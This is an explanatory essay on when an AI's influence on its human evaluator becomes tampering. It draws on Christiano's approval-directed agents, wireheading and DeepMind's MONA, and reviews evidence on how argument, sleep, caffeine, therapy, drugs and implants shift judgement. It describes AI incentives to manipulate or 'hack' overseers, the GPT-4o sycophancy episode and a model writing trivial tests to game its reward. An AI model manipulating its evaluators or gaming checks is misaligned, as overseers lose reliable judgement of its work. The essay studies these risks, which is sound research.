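# Where legitimate influence on a human evaluator ends and tampering begins

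## What is an AI's human evaluator, and why would an AI have reason to change one?

Many AI systems learn from a person's judgement or wait for it before they act. That person is the system's human evaluator, and their approval or rating decides what the AI does or what earns it reward in training. An AI can gain approval, meaning a favourable judgement of an action or plan, either by doing better work or by changing the evaluator. Changing the evaluator can work because an engineer, for example, will judge the same plan differently when she is tired, better informed, less anxious or drugged.

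Influence on an evaluator is anything that changes how the evaluator would judge. Tampering is influence that spoils the evaluator's judgement as a check on the AI. Hardly anyone would call a good argument tampering, and almost everyone would say that covertly drugging the evaluator is, but researchers in AI alignment (the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend) have not agreed on where the line falls between them. Seven influences cover most of the range: argument, education, sleep, caffeine, therapy, antidepressants and neural implants, which are devices that surgeons place in the brain to stimulate it or read its signals.

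### Evaluators at work today

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters, to read two replies to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the finished chatbot reflects the raters' tastes and mistakes.

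Ordinary users do the same job less formally when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, partly using a reward signal drawn from those clicks, and the model became sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer post-mortem, it judged that the thumbs signal may have contributed in combination with other changes. The episode can be explained without supposing that the users changed, because flattery already worked on them.

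Other evaluators are staff who approve what an AI agent is about to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 users were approving 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that rate is weak evidence of inattention on its own. Stronger evidence comes from Hyrax, a software blog that relays Anthropic's figures. It reports that human testers blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while users in production rejected whole plans 39% of the time. If these second-hand figures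 are right, people review plans more carefully than commands, and they become worse evaluators after many prompts.

### Why the evaluator becomes a target

Approval fatigue is accidental, but an AI can also benefit from a more pliable evaluator, and this incentive can come directly from how its designers write its objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if an AI's goal involves any steps that pass through its users or programmers, the AI by default has a reason to optimise those people along with everything else.

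Yudkowsky's *User maximization* (2016) expresses this incentive as a formula. An AI chooses a policy to maximise X, the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the instructions are a constant in the formula, the AI can raise X only by getting better at carrying them out, but if they are a variable, it can also raise X by getting the user to ask for something easier. For example, the AI might have a 5% chance of success if the user wants a cure for a rare disease, but a 99% chance if it talks the user into wanting a reading list about the disease. Similarly, an AI told to maximise the probability that its evaluator says yes can raise that probability by changing the evaluator's state of mind. The extreme case is the heroin model, a thought experiment in which an AI injects someone with heroin and the person then wants more. In later experiments, models trained on user feedback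 learned to manipulate users.

Taking the user out of the formula has a drawback, though. An AI that treats Monday's instructions as a constant has no reason to manipulate the user on Tuesday, but it also has no reason to listen if the user has learned something since then and changed their mind.

### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed an AI that would keep listening to its user and is supposed to have no incentive to manipulate him. His December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, on the wiki Arbital, describes a human overseer named Hugh and an AI named Arthur. For each action Arthur could take, he estimates how Hugh would rate it, from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, which makes him an approval-directed agent. A goal-directed agent instead does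 whatever brings about a given outcome, whether or not anyone would have approved of the steps.

Hugh seldom rates anything himself, because Arthur works from a prediction of how Hugh would rate it. One overseer can therefore run many agents, and the predicted Hugh can have more time and more assistants than the real one. The design can reduce performance. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the good moves. But Christiano expected the design to fail less harmfully, because careless grading by Hugh would lead Arthur to do lackluster work, while a badly specified goal could produce an agent that works against its user and hides it.

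An approval-directed agent, Arthur, doesn't have to leave his overseer, Hugh, unchanged. Christiano wrote that such agents "want their overseers to be wiser and know more", and he imagined Arthur advising Hugh on how to be a better overseer. He expected Hugh's values to stay the same, but was less sure that they would survive very long reflection. Someone who thinks for long enough, or who finds himself inside a thought experiment, may come to care less about the real world or decide that he lives in a simulation. Christiano therefore gave Hugh only a few hours to reflect, which he suggested Hugh might spend at his desk under completely normal conditions.

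### Two ways to raise a rating

A problem arises when Arthur learns what Hugh approves of from ratings that Hugh actually enters, because Arthur's actions can then affect the source of those ratings. Christiano claimed that Arthur would still make no effort to manipulate them. When readers pressed him, he explained that Arthur can affect approval in two ways, by choosing which action Hugh rates or by changing how Hugh rates. A correctly built Arthur takes only the first into account when deciding what to do.

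In Christiano's example, one action raises every rating Hugh gives by 0.2, say by cheering him up, but in either mood Hugh prefers another action by 0.1. Suppose that in his ordinary mood he would rate the cheering action 0.5 and the other action 0.6. An agent that maximises the rating it will actually receive cheers him up, because a cheerful Hugh would rate that action 0.7, while an ordinary Hugh would rate the other 0.6. Arthur instead compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same mood. The other action is ahead by 0.1 whichever mood Arthur predicts, so he takes it. This comparison needs ratings for actions that Arthur did not take, and Hugh must supply some of them.

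One reader, not satisfied, asked whether Arthur would still exploit a flaw in human psychology if he found one, such as an argument that would give Hugh an alien set of values and a high opinion of Arthur. Christiano's answer conceded part of the point. Suppose an unhacked Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0.9 and the hack at 0.1, while a hacked Hugh would rate them at 0.1 and 1. An agent that maximises the ratings it receives would hack, because 1 is higher than 0.9. Arthur instead has to estimate the probability *p* that Hugh will be in the hacked state when he rates. Doing nothing then has an expected rating of 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*, and the hack has 0.1(1 − *p*) + *p*, so the hack rates higher when *p* exceeds about 0.47. But whether Hugh ends up hacked depends on what Arthur does, so *p* is Arthur's forecast of his own behaviour. Either forecast confirms itself, because Arthur will hack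 Hugh if he expects to and behave well if he expects to do that. Christiano thought it hard to know which way such an agent would go.

He trusted two other protections more. Designers can keep each action too small to contain a whole attack, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. Under that definition, *p* is zero for the hack, and the hack scores 0.1. The definition works well against an action that corrupts its own rating. It works less well against a change that an earlier, harmless-looking action made in Hugh last week, because that change is in place whether or not today's action happens.

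*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) connects approval direction to wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. An agent that predicts its reward and maximises it will tamper with whatever supplies the reward. Demski called this the easy problem of wireheading. The fix is to have the agent score its plans with its current utility function (the formula that ranks outcomes), so that a plan to rewrite the formula scores badly. The hard problem arises when the formula refers to what a human likes, because humans can be manipulated too. Approval direction applies the same fix with a person in place of the formula. Today's Hugh judges the plan to brainwash tomorrow's Hugh and rejects it.

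*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes the problems this leaves unsolved. Hugh can't inspect the millions of plans an AI considers, so the AI needs a learned substitute for his judgment, and the substitute's ratings may differ from his. The substitute is also limited to Hugh's knowledge, so it can't evaluate plans described in terms he has never heard of. Milder changes to Hugh raise another problem. Today's Hugh would refuse brainwashing and accept a good night's sleep before rating, but he may have no settled view on a year of therapy that would make him more trusting. Asking him then gives no clear answer in a case where guidance would be useful.

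Christiano himself identified another problem about a year after the original essay. If Hugh has to read proposed actions to rate them, a search for highly rated actions will favour ones that influence his judgment as he reads them. The damage happens when he reads the proposal, even if nobody carries it out. In *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, Christiano accepted that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and added that some researchers regard this as a deal-breaker.

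### An approval-directed agent in the laboratory

For a decade this was mostly argument. Then Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned something close to Christiano's idea into a training method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to maximise the reward for its present step plus the rewards it expects at all later steps, usually discounted for delay, so the agent has a reason to act early in ways that raise its later rewards. MONA drops those later rewards and trains the agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the future. The overseer therefore supplies all the foresight that training rewards.

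In one of their experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them, so it shaped the check it would later face. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With the same feedback, the model trained by MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The evaluator here was partly a set of tests rather than a person, but the incentive to change a human evaluator has the same structure.

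Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but keeps an incentive to control the rating of its current step, for example by making a human rater think the step will turn out well. A step might be a single message, which is enough room for a persuasive argument, so the agent could still have an incentive to persuade the rater that way. It has no such incentive to change the evaluator through a course of study or several months of therapy, because a friendlier evaluator would only increase its rewards at later steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) puts recommendation systems that slowly shift their users' preferences in the same multi-step class. A MONA agent may still propose a night's sleep if the overseer who rates the proposal thinks sleep would help. The theorem covers only what training rewards, so an agent could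 still develop an interest in changing people from another source.

### Ana and the hospital's power supply

Ana, an engineer at a hospital, must approve or reject an AI's plan for the hospital's power supply. The plan retires two of its diesel generators and relies on batteries, with software to switch between sources when the grid fails. She currently has a 0.4 chance of approving it. The AI could send her an argument, enrol her in a course on power systems, make sure she sleeps well the night before, or make sure there is coffee. She could also have therapy for a fear of being blamed, take an antidepressant, or receive a neural implant that alters her mood. Suppose that each of these seven interventions raises her chance of approving from 0.4 to 0.7.

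Real influences differ widely in the size of their effects, but stipulating equal effects rules out the easy answer that tampering is simply influence with a large effect. Since the effect is the same in every case, anyone who objects to the implant but not to the argument must base the objection on how the 0.3 came about.

It can come from a change in Ana's information, such as when she learns that the batteries passed a four-hour test. It can come from a change in her capacity to tell good plans from bad, such as when she is rested and can follow a wiring diagram she would have misread when exhausted. Or it can come from a change in her standard, meaning what she counts as good, such as when she sees the same risk of a blackout as before but minds it less.

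*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes information from capacity in much the same way. It separates whether the relevant cues reach the overseer in time from whether the overseer can notice them and tell them apart. Capacity and standard have rough formal counterparts in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people who must spot faults. The theory describes a judge with two numbers. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how different sound and flawed work look to the judge. The criterion, *c*, marks the judge's threshold between accepting and rejecting.

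An evaluator's ability to spot errors and its level of suspicion can change separately. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to audit recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. The auditors caught more than 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But one auditor became far more suspicious as the accounts grew more detailed, going from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%. The method carries over to Ana, but the numbers do not, because these auditors were machines and always had the decisive evidence in view.

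Suppose that the plan in front of her is sound, that half of all the plans she sees are sound, and that before any influence she lets through 10% of the flawed ones. In the textbook version of the theory, where sound and flawed plans leave two overlapping bell curves of impressions, a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 can then mean very different things:

| Ana's state | Approves a sound plan | Approves a flawed plan | Mistakes per 100 plans |
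|---|---|---|---|
| Before any influence | 40% | 10% | 35 |
| Greater sensitivity, same criterion | 70% | 2% | 16 |
| Same sensitivity, laxer criterion | 70% | 31% | 30 |

The laxer Ana makes slightly fewer mistakes than the original Ana, who rejected most of the sound plans, so a shift in the criterion is not bad in itself. But some mistakes at a hospital do more harm than others. If approving one flawed plan does as much harm as rejecting ten sound ones, the laxer Ana's mistakes do about twice as much harm as the original Ana's, and the sharper Ana's do less than a third as much. If the plan had been flawed, greater sensitivity would have made Ana less likely to approve it, and the AI could have raised her chance of approval to 0.7 only by misinforming her or shifting her criterion.

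Ana's approval of this one plan is not enough to tell which change took place. We could tell from a record of her verdicts on plans of known quality, especially the flawed ones. That test is harder to apply when an influence changes more than how strict she is. Her criterion is how good a plan has to be for her to approve it, whereas her standard also includes what counts as good, such as how much a two-minute blackout on a quiet ward matters against the money saved. If therapy or an implant changes what she counts as good, she will afterwards call some plans sound that she used to call flawed, and someone has to decide whose labels the test should use.

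## How much do argument, education, sleep, caffeine, therapy, antidepressants and brain implants change a person's judgement?

Unlike the equal effects in Ana's example, the real effects of the seven influences are hard to compare, because researchers have measured them in units that can't be converted into one another. Persuasion researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and count how many points the rating moves. Psychologists who study treatments often use a standardised difference, written *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread between individuals. A *d* of 0.5 means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. Much of the evidence on brain implants consists of reports on single patients.

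Nearly all of this research also leaves out the most useful test, which is to count the person's mistakes on sound and flawed plans before and after the influence. We therefore often have to infer whether the person's capacity or standard changed from other things the researchers measured.

### Argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 19 language models could shift the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. In each persuasive conversation, the model was told to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's position. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

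The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models that reframed the issue in moral terms moved people less than either, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. If the models had mainly been changing what people value, moral appeals should have done better. The pattern fits a change in people's information, as when Ana learned that the batteries had passed a four-hour test.

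About a fifth of the models' claims were inaccurate, though, and the share tended to rise with persuasiveness. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts cut the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They look like a by-product of producing many claims quickly, but rewarding a model only for persuasion does nothing to remove them.

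In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, in which the persuader was either an AI or a human. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Of all the findings on argument, this is the closest to Ana's jump from 0.4 to 0.7, although some of these people might have switched without any persuasion.

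AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

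That last result bears most directly on an evaluator's capacity. People came away with more claims and felt they had learned something, about as strongly when the claims were false. The experiment shows that opinions can shift a lot without much discernment, but it didn't test people's discernment before and after, so it can't show that argument left their capacity unchanged.

Most of the shift had also faded five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, which had been 7.3 points. This is less reassuring for oversight than for politics, since an AI that needs Ana's approval only has to keep her persuaded until she gives it.

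### Education

AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among people who knew less (7.0 points). Knowledge may therefore offer some protection, but its effect is hard to isolate because people who stay in education differ in many other ways from those who leave.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, pooled studies that get around this problem. Some compared people who had scored alike on an earlier test and then had different amounts of schooling. Others used laws that raised the school-leaving age, or birthday cut-offs that put children of nearly the same age in different school years. Across 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, an extra year of education raised intelligence test scores by roughly one to five points, a *d* of about 0.1 to 0.3 given the tests' standard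 deviation of 15 points. This is probably the best evidence that any of the seven influences lastingly improves capacity.

Schooling changes attitudes as well. In *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, Cavaillé and Marshall (2019) studied six reforms in five Western European countries that made pupils stay in secondary school longer. The extra schooling made people less opposed to immigration later in life. It may have given them better information or better jobs, or changed what they cared about, but we can't tell which from the reforms. So education may well change both a person's capacity to judge and the standard they judge by at the same time.

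Ana's course on power systems would probably do the same on a smaller scale. It would teach her to read the battery data and what engineers regard as adequate backup, which is partly a matter of standards. A short course may also achieve less than its students expect. The debaters in the 2026 persuasion experiments spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

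### Sleep

Judges are professional evaluators, and *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (Cho, Barnes and Guanara, 2017) suggests that losing an hour of sleep makes them harsher. The start of daylight saving time makes the night from Saturday to Sunday an hour shorter. The study compared sentences that US federal judges gave on the following Monday with those from the Mondays just before and after it, for the years 1992 to 2003. Sentences on the "sleepy Monday" were about 5% longer, which would add three months to a five-year term.

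Spamann (2018) reexamined this result in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* and, with better methods, found no significant effect. In the working-paper version of this comment, Spamann pointed out that the original result held for only one of at least two measures of harshness, and that the other pointed the opposite way. Even on the first measure, the result was statistically significant only because of how Cho and colleagues had transformed the data and which cases they had left out.

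Even a sound result of this kind would have answered only part of the question. A longer average sentence reflects a change in a judge's standard or in how strictly the judge applies it. A tired judge might instead become erratic, too harsh in one case and too lenient in the next, and the average would not show that loss of capacity.

Laboratory research gives more reason to expect both. *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*, an Association for Psychological Science release about the sentencing study, summarises earlier findings that people short of sleep have more trouble weighing risks, are more impulsive and react more strongly to things that look negative or threatening. Trouble weighing risks is a loss of capacity, while a stronger reaction to threats is closer to a change of standard. That reaction would make a tired Ana less likely to approve a risky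 plan, whether or not the plan was sound.

A newer study, *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction*, measures people's willingness to gamble separately from how often they choose the option with the better expected value. Acute sleep restriction and caffeine changed the adolescents' choices only a little. A single bad night may therefore affect considered choices less than many people assume, though a result from adolescents choosing between gambles may not apply to an engineer reading a wiring diagram.

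### Caffeine

Caffeine helps most when people are tired. In *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning*, participants had little chance to sleep for several days and took tests through the night. On a vigilance task, which involved noticing occasional signals, those given caffeine responded correctly to 7.6 signals on average, against 4.8 for those given placebo. They also gave correct answers to logic problems faster, in 1.9 seconds against 2.5. The two groups did equally well on the vigilance task before the sleep restriction began. On the logic problems, they did equally well at the start of each night, and a difference appeared in the early hours.

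*Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis of studies on military personnel, also reports that caffeine improves complex thinking after sleep loss, by 0.54 on a standardised scale like *d*, with a margin of error from 0.16 to 0.93. These are gains in capacity, and the evidence for them is about as direct as any for the seven influences.

Caffeine can also make people easier to persuade. Martin, Hamilton and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of caffeine on persuasion and attitude change*, gave participants orange juice with or without caffeine, then had them read a message that argued against their view. The dose was 3.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or two to three cups of coffee for a 70-kilogram person. When another task distracted the readers, nobody changed their mind, with or without caffeine. When they could concentrate, those who had drunk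 caffeine moved further towards the message. In one of the two experiments, their new attitudes also held up better against a later counter-argument.

Martin and colleagues concluded that caffeine makes people process arguments more thoroughly. If so, its effect should depend on how good the arguments are. *Caffeine, Physiological Arousal, and Mood* (Coney, 2010) describes an earlier experiment by Martin's group in which strong arguments changed the minds of caffeine drinkers and weak ones did not. That result fits an improved capacity to evaluate arguments, in which case coffee before a meeting would help Ana reject a badly argued plan as well as accept a good one. A one-sided message is still a risk. The readers who changed their minds most were those who thought along the same lines as the message, and a more alert reader can do that thoroughly without noticing what the message omits.

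The persuasion findings come mainly from one group of researchers. Coney's own experiment, an undergraduate thesis, found no effect of caffeine on attitudes, but it divided only 36 students among six conditions and could easily have missed an effect. Every participant was a regular caffeine user, and heart rates rose in the placebo group and fell in the caffeine group. Coney suggested that the placebo group was in mild withdrawal, so earlier experiments may have compared people in their normal state with people who were missing their usual caffeine. On that reading, caffeine returns a regular user to her normal state, the natural baseline for comparison, rather than making her unusually persuadable.

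Habit may also influence how caffeine affects risk-taking. In the one earlier experiment on caffeine and adolescent risk-taking, moderate users took more risks after a dose, heavy users took fewer and light users did not change. This result is not enough to predict whether a cup of coffee would raise Ana's standard, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Therapy

Therapy aims to change how a person feels and copes, so it probably changes their judgement at least somewhat. The largest body of evidence is on personality. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) collected 207 studies that measured personality traits during treatment, mostly clinical. Over an average of 24 weeks, the traits changed by about *d* = 0.37, which put the average person beyond where about 64% of people had started.

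Most of the change was in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, guilty or low. According to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, the change came largely in the first weeks of therapy and then levelled off. Roberts said that in about three months of treatment, people's emotional stability increased by about half as much as it does over an adult lifetime (Medical Xpress, 2017). About 50 of the studies tracked people well beyond the end of treatment, and the gains seemed to last.

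These figures may overstate the effect of therapy. Many of the 207 studies had no untreated group, and people tend to enter therapy when they are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. *Does the unified protocol really change personality more than other interventions?* raises this objection to one form of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. That form lowered neuroticism by 0.14 more than other versions of the same therapy did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because this result compares therapies with each other, it provides little evidence about whether therapy in general works.

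Trials with untreated or minimally treated comparison groups are better evidence against the objection. Roberts and colleagues found similar changes in true experiments. One of the clearer trials, *Personality Change following Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Severe Health Anxiety*, compared 40 people who had 12 weeks of online therapy with 41 who had only basic attention from the researchers. Neuroticism fell more in the therapy group and was still lower six months later, while extraversion and aggression hardly changed. Ordinary practice may achieve less. *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months* (Hengartner, von Wyl and colleagues, 2020) followed 47 outpatients in Zurich and found only modest changes, and patients largely kept the same ranking relative to one another.

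The patients in these studies judged only themselves, but it's easy to see how a fall in neuroticism could affect Ana's decisions. An engineer who dreads blame has a reason to reject every plan, because people rarely blame anyone for a plan that never went ahead. If therapy reduces that dread, she'll become less strict and approve more plans, both sound and flawed. Her capacity might also improve if worry had been taking up attention she needed for the wiring diagram. The trials don't show how large either change would be.

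### Antidepressants

Nerve cells signal to one another by releasing chemicals such as serotonin, which they then reabsorb. The most common antidepressants, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), slow the reabsorption of serotonin, so more of it stays between the cells. Researchers are still uncertain why this relieves depression over several weeks.

Personality also changes during antidepressant treatment, but perhaps only because the depression lifts. Depressed people describe themselves gloomily, so a better mood might look like a new personality on a questionnaire. Tang and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Personality change during depression treatment* by comparing an SSRI with a placebo. As Psychiatric News reported in *SSRIs Produce Positive Changes in Two Personality Traits*, 180 people with major depression took one or the other for eight weeks. The placebo group's depression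 improved by 75% as much as the SSRI group's, but their neuroticism and extraversion changed little. If mood explained everything, the placebo group should also have shown most of the personality change.

That trial used paroxetine. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* also compares the drug with placebo and finds that its effect on neuroticism remains after statistical adjustment for the patients' psychological symptoms.

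It is less clear that SSRIs do this to people who aren't depressed. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (2012), Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues randomly assigned 80 healthy relatives of depressed patients to take either a placebo or another SSRI, escitalopram, for four weeks. On one questionnaire, neuroticism fell by 3 points with the drug and rose by 1 with the placebo, a gap that could plausibly be chance. On a second questionnaire, it fell slightly more with the placebo. Knorr and colleagues concluded that the drug had no effect on neuroticism in this group, but a trial this small and short could have missed a modest effect. A newer trial of depressed patients, *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, found lower neuroticism and impulsivity after escitalopram, but it had no group on placebo alone, so we can't tell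 how much the drug contributed.

The case for a change of standard is strongest in moral judgement. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, a third SSRI, and compared it with a placebo and a different drug. When judging moral dilemmas, volunteers on citalopram were less likely to endorse directly harming one person to save a greater number. *Normal Human Variation* explains this result with the best-known dilemma of this type, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a bystander off a footbridge into its path. In a bargaining game, volunteers on citalopram were also less likely to cost the other player money by rejecting an unfair offer.

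A possible mechanism is that serotonin links the expectation of a bad outcome to the impulse to hold back. People normally hesitate when an action may turn out badly, and *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* cites experiments in which a modest reduction in brain serotonin removed that hesitation. In a later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues had people choose how much money they would accept for painful shocks to themselves or to a stranger. The antidepressant citalopram did not change the facts people had or how painful the shocks felt, but it made them give harm more weight, so they were more reluctant to inflict shocks on themselves or the stranger.

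Given this finding, a drug would not necessarily make an evaluator more compliant. Ana may approve the generator plan more readily if an antidepressant relieves her fear of blame, but she may refuse it because of a small risk to patients if the drug makes her more averse to causing harm. An AI seeking her approval would need to know which effect would be stronger, and it could not learn that from current research.

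### Brain implants

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest, which sends a steady current. Doctors use it mostly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Nobody knows exactly how it works. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a leading hypothesis that the current quiets the cells around the electrode much as a small injury would, but only while the stimulator is on.

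*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a Dutch case in which a brain implant impaired a patient's judgement. The patient was a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease, three years after his operation. The stimulation let him move but had made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors changed the settings, his insight and judgement came back, but he could no longer leave his bed. They found no setting that preserved both his judgement and his ability to move.

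He therefore had to choose between a nursing home, where he would be clear-headed but barely able to move, and a psychiatric ward, where he would be mobile but manic. His doctors considered him competent to decide only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose the stimulation and entered the ward under a legal commitment order. It is hard to say whether a clear-headed person can validly consent to losing that clarity. But the case isolates the effect of stimulation on judgement unusually well, because the same man, with the same history and illness, could make the decision without stimulation but not with it.

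That is a loss of capacity, but stimulation can also change what a competent patient chooses. Meier and D'Sa distinguish the two effects and illustrate the second with an invented patient, Ruth, who is deciding about surgery for bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she finds the risks of the bigger operation unacceptable, but with it off, she feels able to face them. She passes the legal test of competence both times because she understands and weighs the same facts. They add that researchers have observed changes in risk aversion in real patients with Parkinson's disease. A competence check on an evaluator would miss a change like Ruth's.

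*The Negative Dimension* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025) describes a dispute over how much and how often brain stimulation changes people. The human rights scholars Ienca and Andorno point to patients who became impulsive or aggressive, or who no longer recognised themselves. Klaming and Haselager cite a man with Tourette's syndrome who took on a childlike identity when the current was high and could not remember it when the current was lowered. The philosopher Jonathan Pugh doubts that the treatment typically changes enough of a person's psychology to break their identity over time. Under the theory that both sides use, that would require losing about half of the ordinary connections of memory, belief, desire and character that link one day to the next.

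That threshold is much too high for an evaluator, though Pugh may well be right about identity. If the implant changed only how much Ana minded a blackout, she could keep her memories, her friends and nearly all her opinions and still become useless as a check on the AI.

Reports of dramatic change are also a poor guide to how often it happens. In their Dutch-language review *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) observed that writers on identity concentrate on patients whose behaviour changed severely. They also warned that when the evidence for a treatment comes from case reports and small series, unusual results are more likely to be published. They noted that divorce or bereavement can also change people's sense of who they are.

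Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports more reassuring results from EARLYSTIM, a randomised trial in which patients with early complications of Parkinson's disease received either deep brain stimulation and medication or medication alone. Stimulation eased their swings in mental state and reduced the behavioural side effects of the medication. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, which may have influenced the results. Even so, the implant may have made judgement steadier overall for this group than drugs alone did.

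### Does the effect grow from argument to implant?

The seven influences are listed roughly from least to most physically invasive, but the evidence doesn't show that their effects grow in that order. Argument has one of the largest well-supported effects, found after conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. An hour of lost sleep had no reliable effect on judges, and four weeks of the antidepressant escitalopram had no clear effect on neuroticism in healthy people.

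How much an influence changes someone's judgement depends at least as much on the conditions as on the type of influence. An argument from a fast AI moves people far more than one from an ordinary member of the public, caffeine does more at four in the morning than at noon, and the same kind of implant left one Dutch patient manic and steadied others. The Dutch patient's mania is the most extreme single outcome, but a case report shouldn't be compared directly with an average over thousands of conversations. It would be fairer to compare him with the most extreme cases of argument, such as someone a recruiter talked into joining a cult.

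The order from argument to brain implants doesn't predict which influences improve a person's capacity to judge and which change the standard they judge by, either. There is better evidence that caffeine, a drug, improves capacity than that argument does. The changes that look most like a new standard occur with education as well as with antidepressants and implants.

| Influence | Main finding | What probably moved | Source |
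|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 12.9 points towards the AI's position, 1.9 after 5 to 10 months | Information, both true and false | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Education | 1 to 5 points on intelligence tests per extra year | Capacity; attitudes also change | Ritchie and Tucker-Drob |
| Sleep | 5% longer sentences after a lost hour, not significant on reanalysis | Unclear | Spamann |
| Caffeine | 0.54 on complex thinking after sleep loss | Capacity | *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* |
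| Therapy | *d* = 0.37 on personality traits over 24 weeks | Probably standard; capacity untested | Roberts and colleagues |
| Antidepressants | More reluctance to harm one person to save others | Standard | Crockett and colleagues, 2010 |
| Brain implants | One patient competent without stimulation, manic with it | Capacity in this case; standard in others | Leentjens and colleagues, 2004 |

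## Does it matter whether an influence reaches the brain through the senses?

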